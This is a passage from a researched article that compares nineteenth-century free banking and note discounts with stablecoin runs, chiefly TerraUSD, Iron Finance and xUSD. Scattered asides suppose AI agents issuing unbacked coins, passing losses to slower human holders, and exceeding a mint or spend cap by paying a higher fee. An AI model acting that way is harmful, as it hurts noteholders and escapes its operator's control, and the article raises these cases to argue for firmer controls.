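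The state's bank commissioners could not keep up with the new banks. Founders filed their papers with county officials, so the commissioners often learned of a bank only when, as they complained, "large issues were in circulation". At the Jackson County Bank, a teller showed them nine boxes that supposedly held $1,000 each and opened one, which was full of silver half dollars. The other eight had a layer of silver on top of lead and nails or, in one case, broken window glass.

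People called such banks wildcat banks, supposedly because their owners set them up where wildcats roamed and few noteholders could find them. In Dwyer's balance sheet for a Michigan wildcat, the bank holds no bonds or specie. The bank's only asset is $100,000 of loans to its own stockholders, against $50,000 of notes and $50,000 of capital that nobody has paid in. The owners have printed notes, lent them to themselves and spent them. An AI agent that issued a coin and counted its own promises as the reserve would have the same balance sheet.

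Estimates of noteholders' losses are rough. About $2 million of Michigan notes remained outstanding towards the end of 1839, and the banks redeemed them at about 39 cents on the dollar, a loss of about $1.2 million, or roughly 60%. If the banks had issued the full $4 million the law allowed, the same loss would be 30% of all notes. Dwyer considers 60% an overestimate and 30% probably an underestimate.

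New York passed its free banking law in 1838. Holders of its free banks' notes lost 4% of their value in 1842, 0.4% in 1848, and less than 0.1% in every later year up to 1863. These figures are averages over all the notes. Holders of notes from banks that failed lost 42% in 1842, but only 3.7% a year on average in the 1850s.

New York's better security explains part of the contrast with Michigan. New York accepted its own state bonds and refused personal guarantees. It also accepted mortgages on land, as Michigan had, but they seem to have caused less trouble in New York. Michigan was a frontier state whose new banks had no reputation and opened during a national suspension of payments, so nobody could test whether they would redeem their notes. New York's legislature also corrected its law when it found a fault.

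### Bonds that counted for more than their price

The fault was that from 1838 to 1840 New York valued the bonds at par, even when they sold for less. In Dwyer's example, a founder pays $80,000 for bonds with a face value of $100,000. The state counts them as $100,000 of security and supplies that amount in notes. The public is slightly wary, so the founder can exchange the notes for only $90,000 of goods and coin, but still makes $10,000. If the founder then leaves the state and lets the bank fail, the bonds fetch $80,000, and the people who gave $90,000 for the notes lose $10,000.

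The founder could repeat the process if bond sellers accepted the notes at face value. The first $100,000 of notes would buy bonds with a face value of $125,000, which would secure another $125,000 of notes. Notes outstanding would then total $225,000, backed by bonds worth $180,000. The founder would hold $125,000 in spendable notes after an outlay of $80,000. Each dollar of notes would still have 80 cents of backing, but the noteholders' total shortfall would have grown from $20,000 to $45,000.

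In 1840 New York began to count bonds at par or at their market price, whichever was lower, and other states adopted the same rule. The economist Hugh Rockoff, who reopened the study of free banking in the 1970s, argued that valuation at par explained wildcat banking in general. Dwyer reports that later researchers found the practice only in New York in those two years. Valuation at par therefore can't account for most of the failures elsewhere.

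Closing it gave banks a reason to avoid bonds priced well above par, even when these were safer, because a bond that sold for $110 now counted for only $100. Dwyer suggests this may be why banks in Illinois and Wisconsin held so many southern bonds. Illinois banks had another reason to hold out-of-state bonds. According to *Illinois Free Banking Experience* (Economopoulos, 1988), the state at first supplied notes for only 80% of the value of its own bonds but for 100% of the value of other states' bonds.

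Illinois law also had a loophole. It valued each bond at its average price over the previous six months, and from February 1857 a bank could receive notes for 90% of that average, up to par. After a sudden fall, the average stayed above the market price. In April 1861, someone who bought Tennessee bonds could have received 45% more in notes than the bonds had cost. Economopoulos found in the state auditor's records that none of the banks that later failed had opened in the months when this gap was widest. Two existing banks bought southern bonds in those months, for $5,000 in total. Perhaps bankers ignored the opportunity because hardly anyone still wanted Illinois notes. Software that compares prices all day would be less likely to miss such a gap, and a smart contract that values collateral at an out-of-date price creates the same opportunity.

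### Fraud or falling bonds

*New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* (Rolnick and Weber, 1983) used state auditors' reports from New York, Wisconsin, Indiana and Minnesota to test historians' long-held view that swindlers were to blame for the failures. Of 709 free banks in the four states, 339 closed, but only 104 are known to have paid their noteholders less than par. Many of the others had simply gone out of business.

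In an earlier paper, *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures*, Rolnick and Weber (1982) argued that most failures came when bond prices were falling. A free bank promised to pay a fixed sum on demand, but its security was long-term debt whose price could drop at any time. According to Economopoulos's summary, they could place 96 of the 104 failures in periods of falling or steady prices, including 76 in periods of falling prices. Only eleven fitted the fraud explanation alone. Minnesota remains a difficult case for their argument, because nine of its sixteen free banks failed, with losses of about 70 cents on the dollar, and Rockoff regarded the state as a prime example of wildcat banking.

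Illinois was a good place to test the argument because it had a reputation for wildcat banks and Rolnick and Weber had not studied it. The state had 95 free banks in October 1860, and southern bonds made up 68% of the bonds backing their notes. As the southern states seceded and the Civil War began, the price of Tennessee bonds fell by 55% in a year. The bank commissioners told 22 banks to deposit more security in November 1860, and told all but 17 to do so in 1861. Most owners let their banks fail rather than comply. By April 1862, 80 banks had failed and 17 remained.

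Economopoulos checked the failed banks for three signs of a wildcat bank: a life of less than a year, a location with fewer than 200 inhabitants, and an opening date when the valuation rule allowed an instant profit. Of these banks, 52 had none of the signs and 37 had at least one. Only the Farmers' Bank of New Canton had all three. More than half of the failed banks had operated for over two years, which makes it less likely that they were set up as quick frauds.

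This is strong evidence that deliberate fraud was not the main cause, but the bankers may still have been reckless. A bank can put all its money into one kind of bond and look respectable for years, until the price falls. In early 1857 the Illinois commissioners had warned that Missouri bonds secured over two-thirds of the state's notes. The legislature responded with the 90% rule, but a 10% margin gave little protection against a 55% fall.

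The bankers' motives also made little difference to noteholders. Economopoulos puts the loss on failed Illinois banks at up to 33 cents on the dollar, while Dwyer gives a simple average across banks of about 22%. Noteholders lost about $3.5 million in total, compared with $2.1 million in Rolnick and Weber's four states combined. An AI agent that did not intend to cheat anyone could do similar harm by putting its entire reserve in one asset chosen for its yield.

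Falling bond prices and runs on banks could also worsen each other. Bond prices fell first in Illinois, but the Indiana panic of 1854 began when neighbouring Ohio banned small notes from out-of-state banks, which led holders to redeem Indiana notes. The price of Indiana bonds, which made up about two-thirds of the security for the notes, then fell by around 10% in two months. Dwyer compares the discounts on notes in the three panics with holders' final losses.

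| Panic | Usual discount before | Discount during the panic | Average final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 1854 | 1.5% | 25% or more at most banks | 12% at banks known to have failed |
| Wisconsin, 1861 | 2.75% | 20% or more | 7% |
| Illinois, 1861 | 2.25% | 60% or more | 22% |

Noteholders who sold in the panic generally lost more than those who waited for the state to sell the bonds. The Illinois authorities seem to have understood this, as they delayed bond sales for fear of pushing prices down further and let holders swap their notes for the bonds themselves. A smart contract programmed to sell collateral once its price fell below a set level would have sold the bonds as soon as that happened.

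Wisconsin's banks agreed to suspend payments together, and 47% of them closed, compared with 87% in Illinois. Dwyer estimates that joint suspension reduced noteholders' losses by about 20 percentage points. This supports Diamond and Dybvig's argument that a halt can protect those who wait, although the evidence comes from two states in one crisis.

Wisconsin's bankers also showed how a coordinated response can go wrong. They decided to stop accepting ten banks' notes at par, but announced it only after some employers had paid wages in those notes, and the workers rioted. People who knew of the decision early had passed their losses on to the workers. Fast trading agents could similarly pass losses on to slower human holders of a stablecoin.

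### What brought notes to par

Congress created a new class of national banks in 1863 and soon taxed state bank notes out of existence. US government bonds held by the Treasury backed the national bank notes, so the quality of the security was no longer in doubt. Redemption was still inconvenient because a holder could get specie only from the issuing bank or its agent in a large city, and dealers in New York still discounted notes from remote places.

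In 1874 the Treasury began redeeming national bank notes at its offices around the country. Each bank had to keep money equal to 5% of its circulating notes in a redemption fund at the Treasury. The Treasury could pay a holder from the fund and send the note back to the bank, which had to replace the money. Carlson credits this change with bringing every national bank's notes to par. The notes stayed at par even in panics. When banks stopped paying their depositors, people sold claims on frozen deposits at a discount, but newspaper reports suggest they treated notes and specie as equivalent.

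The economist George Selgin, a defender of free banking, disagrees about the cause. In a 2017 essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, he credits an 1864 law that required every national bank to accept the others' notes at par in payment of debts. He writes that the redemption office "never worked very well" because banks mostly sent it notes too worn to use. Carlson's own account gives Selgin some support, because the general public seems to have taken the notes at par even before 1874, and only banks and brokers dealt in discounts. The 1864 rule was therefore probably more important to the public, while the Treasury's offices mattered more to banks and brokers.

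The 1864 rule gave banks little reason to send a rival's notes back for specie, because they could pass them on at par. Selgin and White (1994), in *Monetary Reform and the Redemption of National Bank Notes, 1863–1913*, describe complaints from the time that the system could not remove excess notes when demand for them was low.

National bank notes were not purely private money either. The Atlanta Fed quotes an official report of 1874 saying that the United States "guarantees the final payment of the notes". If a bank failed, the Treasury paid the holders and later recovered what it could. The notes' record in panics is therefore as much evidence for a government guarantee as for any redemption rule.

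Canada is a better test, because its government gave no such guarantee and required no bonds. *Canadian Bank Notes and Dominion Notes* (Fung, Hendry and Weber, 2017) describes a system in which banks issued notes against their general assets, up to the amount of their capital, and could open branches anywhere. Of the 55 banks that operated between Confederation (1867) and 1890, three failed with losses to noteholders. The Bank of Acadia lasted less than four months in 1873 and left most of its noteholders with nothing. The Mechanics Bank of Montreal, which failed in 1879, paid 57.5 cents on the dollar, and the Bank of Prince Edward Island, which failed in 1881, paid 59.5 cents.

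Canadian shareholders had double liability, and the authorities enforced it in all three cases, but it did not raise enough money. Noteholders had to share the proceeds with depositors and other creditors. In 1880 Parliament gave noteholders the first claim on a failed bank's assets. Canadian banks typically had assets worth six to ten times their notes, so even a bank at the low end of that range could lose five-sixths of its assets and still cover every note. No bank that failed after 1881 caused its noteholders a final loss.

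But noteholders could still wait a long time to be paid. When the Consolidated Bank failed in 1879, holders who needed cash right away sold their notes at discounts of 10% to 25%, while those who waited were paid in full. Holders of Maritime Bank notes waited more than two years after the bank stopped paying in 1887. Selgin blames that delay on the government of New Brunswick, which went to court to be paid first despite the 1880 law.

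The Bank Act of 1890 dealt with distance and delay through three measures:

- **Redemption agencies.** Every bank had to redeem its notes in seven cities, from Halifax on the Atlantic to Victoria on the Pacific. Fung and colleagues found no reports of discounts on the notes of working banks after this.
- **A common fund.** Each bank paid in 5% of its circulation. If a failed bank had not arranged to redeem its notes within two months, the fund would do so, and the other banks would make up any shortfall, at no more than 1% of their own circulation a year.
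- **Interest during suspension.** The notes of a suspended bank earned 6% a year until the day its liquidator was ready to redeem them.

The fund never had to pay out. The interest had a more visible effect. At 6%, it was more than other safe assets paid, so other banks readily accepted a failed bank's notes as an investment, and the notes sometimes sold above par. Parliament cut the rate to 5% in 1900, partly for this reason. The interest weakened the motive for a run by paying holders to wait. This could work only because holders already expected to be repaid eventually, and their first claim on the bank's assets gave them good reason to.

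Canada's bankers also rescued one another. On the evening of October 12, 1906, they learned that the Bank of Ontario could not open the next morning. The Bank of Montreal agreed to take over its assets and debts if other banks would share any loss. The Bank of Ontario opened on time under its new owner's name, and its noteholders and depositors were paid in full.

Fung and colleagues conclude that Canadian notes became fully safe and uniform because the government intervened. Selgin replies that the bankers had thought of the reforms themselves. One of them circulated a plan in December 1888, and within a year most banks had agreed to redeem each other's notes locally, which largely ended the discounts for distance before the law passed. He adds that the notes of the three banks that failed with losses made up less than 2% of those in circulation. He seems to be right about the distance discounts.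 The law's contribution is clearer for failed banks, because a promise to pay interest after failure is worth little unless someone can enforce it against the liquidator.

Selgin also contrasts Canada with the United States, where 330 national banks failed between 1863 and 1896 and left $35.6 million of $98.3 million in creditors' claims unpaid. This comparison is weak evidence about notes, because the figures cover creditors of every kind and the bonds at the Treasury protected American noteholders from these failures.

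### Private clearing and the "no questions asked" test

In a few places, banks brought their notes to par with little help from government. The Suffolk Bank of Boston began to clear the notes of other New England banks in 1824. Each country bank kept a deposit at the Suffolk, which accepted the bank's notes at par and charged them to the deposit. By 1838 more than 300 banks redeemed their notes this way. This saved people a journey to the issuing bank. It also discouraged banks from issuing too many notes, because the excess would soon reach Boston and drain their deposits. The system kept New England's notes at par until 1858.

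Scottish banks achieved the same result by running branches across the country and accepting each other's notes. Adam Smith wrote in 1776, with Scotland in mind, that notes a sound bank always pays on demand are equal in value to gold and silver.

These cases bear on a dispute about whether private money can ever work well. The economist Gary Gorton and several co-authors judge money by whether people accept it with "no questions asked", meaning "without reservation or costly due diligence". A dollar bill passes this test because nobody checks who issued it, but a free bank note failed whenever a merchant had to look up the bank. Gorton and his co-authors conclude that private money cannot pass without government backing. In an article on stablecoins, Gorton and Zhang (2025) write that every major economy came to consider privately issued money "too dangerous to tolerate", and that the GENIUS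 Act, the new US stablecoin law, ignores this history.

*The Last Word on Stablecoins and Free Banking* quotes Hyun Song Shin of the Bank for International Settlements, who says that stablecoins carry their issuer's name, as free bank notes did, and so trade at varying prices. It also quotes Philip Lane of the European Central Bank, who warns of runs like those on free banks, whose notes he describes as "backed by Treasury bonds". This description is misleading, because the free banks that failed in Illinois and Indiana mostly held state bonds. The notes backed entirely by US government bonds were issued by the national banks, and those notes held their value.

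Selgin replies, in an essay reprinted by AIER, a US research institute, that Gorton and his co-authors generalise from one bad case. He mainly criticises a paper by Gorton, Ross and Ross, but says Gorton's work with Zhang has the same flaw. Besides Scotland, New England and Canada, he cites Sweden, where private banks issued notes alongside the state's bank until 1904. These private banks gradually agreed to accept each other's notes at par, and none ever failed to redeem its notes in full. He attributes the discounts on American notes largely to laws that stopped banks from opening branches. Even those discounts shrank, and he calculates in the Cato essay that someone who bought all the northern states' notes at face value in the autumn of 1863 and sold them to brokers in New York or Chicago would have lost less than 1%.

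Selgin is right that private money can reach par without a government guarantee, because it has done so several times. But his examples do not show that it will do so wherever the law leaves issuers alone. In each of them, established banks regularly collected one another's notes and returned them for payment, which quickly put pressure on careless issuers. Michigan had free entry into banking but no such system. AI agents that issued their own coins would start out closer to Michigan's situation, because no group of rivals would be checking every day that they could pay.

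### Owners within reach of a court

The nineteenth-century rules assumed that a bank had owners whom a court could find. Dwyer shows why this mattered with a third balance sheet. A founder with $5,000 borrows money to buy bonds, receives notes for them, and buys more bonds with the notes, repeating this until the bank has $50,000 of bonds and $50,000 of notes. The founder then repays the original loan with notes. On paper the bank looks as solid as the one at the start of this section, but $45,000 of its assets is a loan to the founder. If the bank fails, the founder owes that $45,000 plus another $50,000 under double liability. Noteholders are fairly safe if the founder owns a farm or a house in the state. If the founder has nothing else, or can leave with it, the claim to that $95,000 is worthless.

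An AI agent has no personal property to seize, and if its operator is a company with $1,000 of share capital, double liability adds only another $1,000 from shareholders. Rules that put assets out of the issuer's control would carry over better. Bonds held by the state protected noteholders even when no one could find the bank's owner, and a first claim on assets works in the same way as long as a court can reach the assets.

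The other assumption was that money moved slowly. Notes took days to travel back to the bank, which is partly why $5,000 of specie could support $50,000 of notes. The Illinois commissioners gave banks four months to make up their missing security, and the Bank of Montreal had a night to arrange its rescue. No bank in these records faced holders who could all redeem within seconds, so they cannot show whether a 5% fund or a joint suspension would work against AI agents.

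Speed removes the problem that most annoyed merchants, since a digital dollar costs the same to send any distance. But easy redemption still seems to matter. Carlson cites research by Ma, Zeng and Zhang, who found that USDC, which many firms can redeem directly with the issuer, stays closer to a dollar than its larger rival USDT, which only a few firms can redeem directly.

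## TerraUSD and other stablecoins without adequate reserves

TerraUSD (UST), the coin run by Terraform Labs, was an algorithmic stablecoin, meaning that trading rules and a companion token, LUNA, were supposed to hold it at a dollar without full outside reserves. Anyone could exchange one UST at any time for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA. About 18.5 billion UST were outstanding when its price collapsed in May 2022. Investors lost over $40 billion on the two tokens, according to *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025). *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) uses public transaction records to trace how a few large holders left and others followed.

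### A dollar's worth of LUNA

Anyone could also make the reverse swap, handing over a dollar's worth of LUNA, which the program destroyed, for one new UST. If UST slipped to 97 cents, a trader could buy a coin, swap it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep three cents. Buying pushed the price of UST up, and the swap reduced the number of UST coins. When UST rose above a dollar, the opposite trade created new coins and pushed the price down. Terraform relied on this kind of trading, called arbitrage, to keep UST at a dollar.

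The amount owed was fixed in dollars, so the number of LUNA the program created depended on LUNA's price, which it took from exchanges every 30 seconds. Suppose a small version of the system has 100 million stablecoins and 2.5 million LUNA outstanding. At $80 each, the LUNA is worth $200 million in total, or $2 per stablecoin.

| Price of LUNA | New LUNA for one million coins | Compared with the original 2.5 million |
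|---|---|---|
| $80 | 12,500 | 0.5% |
| $1 | 1 million | 40% |
| $0.01 | 100 million | 4,000% |

People who swap their coins to leave will sell the new LUNA straight away. If the first million coins are swapped when LUNA is at $80, and the sales push it down by 5% to $76, all the LUNA is worth about $191 million. The swap has retired $1 million of coins but the backing has fallen by $9 million, so each remaining coin is backed by $1.93 of LUNA instead of $2.00. The next million coins create more LUNA because its price is lower. If LUNA fell to one cent, a single swap of a million coins would leave the original LUNA holders with about 2% of all LUNA. They can see this coming and do better to sell first, which lowers the price again in a loop that traders call a death spiral.

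A swap does not always weaken the backing. Liu and colleagues compare UST to convertible debt, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares in the borrower. If buyers of LUNA had treated every UST as a claim on LUNA's value, LUNA's price would already have reflected the new tokens, and a swap need not have moved it. The danger arises when buyers ignore that claim or are mostly speculating, and it grows as the total value of UST approaches that of LUNA. Speculation seems to have mattered a great deal, because exchanges and accounts linked to Terraform and the network's administration made up 84% of LUNA's trading volume on the Terra blockchain.

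### Anchor's 19.5%

Most people held UST to earn interest. Anchor, a savings and lending program on the Terra blockchain, paid depositors about 19.5% a year, while similar programs on Ethereum paid 2% to 3% on other stablecoins in early 2022. Just before the crash, Anchor held around 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST.

Lenders normally pay depositors out of what borrowers pay, but at Anchor the cost of borrowing after subsidies was always below the deposit rate. Many users borrowed from Anchor and redeposited the money immediately to collect the difference, and these loans made up between 20% and 60% of the total. By April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. Terraform had put $71 million into Anchor's reserve in July 2021, and the Luna Foundation Guard, a fund that Terraform's co-founder Do Kwon announced in January 2022, added $510 million that February. Both got the money by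 swapping LUNA for UST. Anchor was therefore paying interest on existing UST with newly created UST, and every payment added to the claims on LUNA.

The procedure for correcting this was slow. Holders of Anchor's token voted on the deposit rate, and their income grew with deposits, so they had a reason to keep the rate high even though LUNA holders carried the risk. In March 2022 they agreed to a gradual reduction, which took effect on May 1, six days before the run. The rate could change by at most 1.5 percentage points a month, so cutting it from 19.5% to 3% would have taken 11 months.

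UST had lost its peg once before, in May 2021, when LUNA fell from $16 to $4 and UST traded as much as 10% below a dollar. Terraform made nearly all the swaps of UST into LUNA and presumably kept the LUNA off the market. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Kwon also arranged for a trading firm to secretly buy large amounts of UST, then claimed that the algorithm had restored the price on its own. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025 and received a 15-year sentence that December.

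The rescue was possible partly because UST was then about a ninth of its later size. Liu and colleagues found that older accounts lost more in 2022, and they suggest that surviving the 2021 episode may have persuaded some owners that the system was stable. An AI agent that judged UST by its price history could have made the same mistake, because that history showed the recovery but not who had paid for it.

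### The run of May 2022

LUNA peaked at $119.18 on April 5, 2022, and then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. By May 7, all the LUNA in circulation was worth only about $4 billion more than all the UST. Depositors had been leaving Anchor at an increasing rate since April.

On May 7, two large accounts, which researchers call Wallet A and Wallet B, withdrew roughly 400 million UST from Anchor, about 2% of the supply. Wallet A began at around 5 a.m. and sent its coins to the exchange Binance. Wallet B moved 175 million to the Ethereum blockchain at about noon. At 9:44 p.m., as part of a planned move to a new pool, Terraform took 150 million UST out of a pool on Curve, an automated exchange where holders could trade UST for other stablecoins. Four minutes later, Wallet A withdrew its last 85 million from Anchor and sold them on Curve in one trade, pushing UST 0.8% below a dollar. Wallet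 B then sold 150 million, other large holders sold too, and the discount reached 2.5% before Terraform's trading bots bought enough to bring it back to 0.5%.

Liu and colleagues think Terraform's change of pools may have served as a signal to leave, because the system was already weak. The change alone should not have alarmed anyone, since the pool still held the same amount of the other stablecoins for sellers to take.

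Over the next two days Terraform and the Luna Foundation Guard defended the price. On May 6 the foundation held about 80,300 bitcoin and $50 million in other stablecoins. The two spent nearly all of this, about $2.5 billion, on UST and LUNA. Depositors kept withdrawing, but UST stayed close to a dollar until the evening of May 9, when the total value of LUNA fell to that of UST. Many investors seem to have taken this to mean that LUNA could no longer cover UST, which dropped to 75 cents.

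The fund was worth less than a seventh of the UST supply, and traders knew it. Its purchases mostly benefited the people who sold to it while the price was near a dollar. The foundation exchanged its bitcoin for tokens that were soon almost worthless. According to *Complaint* (Snyder, 2026), a lawsuit by the administrator winding up Terraform's affairs, the foundation's holdings rose between May 7 and May 16 from about 700,000 UST to over 1.8 billion, and from 1.7 million LUNA to over 222 million.

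After May 9, the loop between the two tokens drove the collapse. During the week, holders swapped 7.42 billion UST for LUNA. The supply of LUNA rose from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion between May 11 and May 13, and its price fell to about a millionth of a dollar, so the entire supply was worth around $6 million. Each LUNA also carried one vote on how to run the network, so outsiders could buy enough cheap tokens to take control of it. To keep its share of the votes, Terraform swapped a large amount of its own UST for LUNA, which increased the supply further.

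The swap stopped on May 13. On the same day, the Terra network halted its blockchain and Binance suspended trading in LUNA, according to *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024). By then UST was below 20 cents. The people running the network could have halted it at any time, but did so only six days after the first large withdrawals.

### Who got out

Liu and colleagues used 228 million transactions on the Terra blockchain between October 2020 and May 15, 2022, and trading records from 19 exchanges. They grouped accounts by how much UST each had in Anchor on May 6. They calculated each account's loss by comparing the market value of its tokens before the run with what it still held, or had moved elsewhere, by the end of May 13.

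| UST in Anchor before the run | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Over 10 million | 26% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 32% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% |
| Under 1,000 | 76% |

By the end of May 12, the largest accounts had withdrawn almost everything from Anchor, while those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST, which started withdrawing nearly two days later, still had about half their money there. The smallest accounts kept depositing until May 10, and many small holders bought UST at a discount, hoping it would recover. Trading experience mattered as well as wealth. Among accounts of similar size, those that had used several exchanges or moved tokens between blockchains lost less, except in the largest group. These categories are rough because one person can own several accounts, but the differences are too large for that to explain them.

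All of these people could see the same public record, but most small holders lacked the skill or time to follow it. AI agents would make this much easier. A saver's agent could have noticed Wallet A's first withdrawal within seconds, and the first few savers to use one would have done well. Agents could not have rescued everybody, because the large holders escaped by selling to others, including small savers who were still buying. Liu and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that investors' ability to watch each other on the blockchain "amplified the speed of the run". If all of Anchor's 160,000 depositors had used fast agents, the defence fund might have lasted an hour instead of two days. The losses would have fallen on different people, but the total would probably have been much the same.

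A public record can also contain false evidence. Terraform claimed that Chai, a Korean payment app, processed billions of dollars of purchases on its blockchain. The U.S. Attorney's Office says Chai used ordinary payment networks, and that Kwon and his associates used an automated process to copy Chai's transactions onto the blockchain. An agent checking the blockchain for purchases made with Terra's coins would have found many entries that looked real.

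### Whether someone attacked it

Liu and colleagues consider it unlikely that a single party deliberately broke TerraUSD's peg. In their account, several large holders left within hours of each other, after months in which the subsidies grew, LUNA lost value and depositors became uneasy. They do not claim that the run was inevitable. Deliberate manipulation remains a popular explanation, and *Stablecoins* (2025), a survey of the field, still attributes the collapse to "an attack involving a large sell-off" combined with the excess minting of LUNA.

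The courts are now considering Snyder's narrower accusation that Jane Street, a large US trading firm, got confidential information from people at Terraform, sold its UST on May 7 in time to avoid losses, and hastened the collapse. Liu and colleagues had noted an online allegation that Wallet A belonged to Jane Street and Wallet B to Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that later failed. Jane Street denies insider trading and manipulation, and says Snyder is trying to make it pay for Terraform's own fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Seeks Dismissal of Terraform Insider-Trading Suit* (2026). In June 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether the judge should dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Snyder v. Jane Street Group, LLC et al* (2026).

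Jump Trading, which other court filings identify as the firm behind the 2021 rescue, is also a defendant. Snyder sued Jump in December 2025, and Jump called the suit an attempt to dodge a fine against Terraform, according to Craig's *Jane Street dismisses insider trading allegations over role in $40bn Terra collapse*. In a separate case, a court has ruled that Jump must face most of a proposed class action by investors, according to Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*.

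Snyder could win against Jane Street without contradicting *Anatomy of a Run*. Someone with inside information sells early because the system is weak, and the sale may well hasten its collapse. For a coin's designer, the size of the sale matters more than who is selling. Withdrawals of 2% of the supply were enough to start the run, and a coin that can survive only if no large holder sells is unsafe, whatever a holder's reason for selling.

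### Iron Finance and a partial reserve

The same loop had already destroyed a smaller coin, Iron Finance's IRON, in June 2021. The writer Nat Eliason describes IRON as about 75% backed by USDC, with the rest depending on the project's own token, TITAN. Redeeming a million IRON would yield about $750,000 in USDC and $250,000 in new TITAN. That $250,000 is about 4,200 new tokens when TITAN trades at $60, but 25 million when it trades at one cent.

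Rekt's *Iron Finance* describes the collapse of Iron Finance as a "stampede" rather than a hack. Its token, TITAN, had become overpriced, perhaps because people bought it to earn advertised returns of around 50,000% a year. When holders panicked, its price fell from $60 to nothing, and the money in the system shrank from $2 billion to about $260 million. Iron Finance called this "the world's first large-scale crypto bank run", as quoted in Apricitas' *Stabilizing an Unstable Coin*.

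*Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins* (Adams and Ibert, 2022), a Federal Reserve note on the case, compares a stablecoin run to a run on a money market fund, which also promises a stable value without a guarantee. Even with TITAN at zero, each IRON was still backed in principle by about 75 cents of USDC, while a UST had no backing outside the system except a share of whatever the defence fund had left. But the missing 25 cents gave IRON holders a reason to redeem first, and each redemption put more TITAN on the market.

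Terraform launched TerraUSD's final and fastest expansion after the run on IRON. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics post *Stablecoins and Crypto Shocks* lists that run alongside the run on TerraUSD and USDC's fall to 88 cents in March 2023. USDC's fall had a different cause, a bank failure.

### A coin backed by a trading portfolio

Some newer coins have no companion token and are backed by trading positions or loans instead of cash. Stream Finance, a company that offered returns on cryptocurrency deposits, issued one called xUSD. Coinspeaker, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the xUSD fund grew from $40 million to nearly $400 million within months while displaying a flat 15% return. Trading profits normally vary, so a constant rate should have worried depositors, as Anchor's 19.5% should have.

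On November 3, 2025, an outside manager told Stream that it had lost about $93 million of the fund's assets. Stream stopped all withdrawals and deposits and hired lawyers to investigate (The Block, *Stream Finance halts withdrawals and deposits after $93 million loss disclosed*, 2025). The coin was already falling before the announcement. *Contagion Fears Loom as Stream Finance Discloses $93 Million Loss* (Squiffs) describes a preceding week of public argument between Stream and an anonymous large investor over how the company managed risk. The price fell to 53 cents within an hour of the news and later to a low of 29 cents (Roy, *Stream Finance halts withdrawals after $93M loss and xUSD depeg*, 2025).

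If the fund held $400 million, a loss of $93 million would have left about 77 cents for each dollar of deposits, but the market price was far lower. Holders may have doubted that the remaining assets were sound, or needed cash and had no other way to get it, like the Illinois noteholders who sold at a 60% discount in 1861. Suspending withdrawals could not reassure them, because Stream had not said in advance when it would suspend them and could not yet say how much was left.

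Stream's weak point was an outside manager, not an algorithm, and that manager could lose a quarter of the fund before holders heard about it. An AI agent that traded a coin's reserve would be in the same position, so limits on how much of the reserve any one manager can put at risk would be as useful for an agent as for a person.

### Correct code and a bad rule

Terra's swap program worked as intended. It calculated how many LUNA tokens made a dollar at the current price and created them, eventually by the trillions. An audit comparing the code with its specification could not have found the fault, because the fault was in the specification. Much of the work on the safety of automated issuers concerns whether the software follows its instructions, but an AI agent that followed Terraform's rule perfectly would produce the same result. The useful test before launch is to repeat the arithmetic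 in the table above with the companion token at one dollar and at one cent, and see who would still want to hold the token.

An agent might do better than fixed code if it could recognise the spiral and had the authority to stop it. But the people in charge of Terra had that authority, and they spent two days buying coins and then let the supply of LUNA multiply for four more. An agent instructed to defend the peg could easily make the same choice faster.

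One of Terraform's safeguards was arbitrage, which had corrected small deviations in UST's price, but during the crash it depended on people being willing to hold LUNA, even for a few minutes. Liu and colleagues estimate that at most 700 million of Anchor's 12 billion UST went through the official swap. Most depositors sold on exchanges instead, apparently because of the swap's fees and the risk that LUNA would fall before they could sell it. The main exception was Alameda Research, a trading firm with privileged access to the exchange FTX. Joshi's later study of the large exchanges also presents direct evidence that the arbitrage broke down.

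Terraform had limited daily swaps between LUNA and UST to prevent manipulation. Without a limit, a trader could sell LUNA to depress its price, swap UST for an inflated number of LUNA, buy more LUNA to push the price back up, and swap everything into a larger amount of UST. The limit began at $400,000 a day and rose in stages to $20 million, $135 million and, in February 2022, $293 million. Swaps beyond the limit were still allowed, but at a higher fee. In November 2021 the network converted 88.7 million LUNA from a community fund within a few days, at fees of about 30%, and raised the supply of UST from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion. During the run, people paid the rising fee whenever UST's discount made it worthwhile. An operator who wants to cap what an agent can mint or spend therefore needs a control that rejects transactions above the cap, even if the agent is willing to pay a higher fee.

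A low limit on redeeming TerraUSD for LUNA stops arbitrage from restoring the price, which is why some users blamed the limit for the trouble in 2021, while a high limit lets holders create LUNA faster than anyone will buy it. No limit solves both problems when the coin is backed only by a token that loses value as people redeem.

The Luna Foundation Guard, TerraUSD's defence fund, had outside assets, but it was too small and depended on one person's decisions. Terraform presented it as independent, but the U.S. Attorney's Office says that Kwon controlled it throughout, often made large decisions without its governing body, and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars from it.

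Terra most lacked a reserve of outside assets equal in value to the coins and controlled by someone other than the issuer. It also had no rule to stop the creation of UST when the total value of LUNA came too close to that of the coins, although the program already had the figures needed to check this. Halting swaps at a preset ratio, such as $1.50 of LUNA outstanding for each UST, would have prevented the issue of trillions of LUNA tokens, but it would not have made the coins worth a dollar. A halt protects holders who wait when sound assets remain to pay them, as they did for the noteholders in Wisconsin, whereas UST holders would have been waiting for a share of LUNA.

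## Reserve-backed stablecoins and errors in issuing or crediting money

Unlike TerraUSD, USDC had a reserve of bank deposits and government securities worth as much as the coins in circulation. Its price still fell to 86 cents in March 2023, because its issuer, Circle, could not access part of the reserve and had stopped redeeming coins for the weekend. A reserve also offers no protection if the issuer can create coins without adding to it. One issuer accidentally created unbacked coins in 2025, and a thief created unbacked coins of another issuer's stablecoin in 2026.

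### A weekend without redemption

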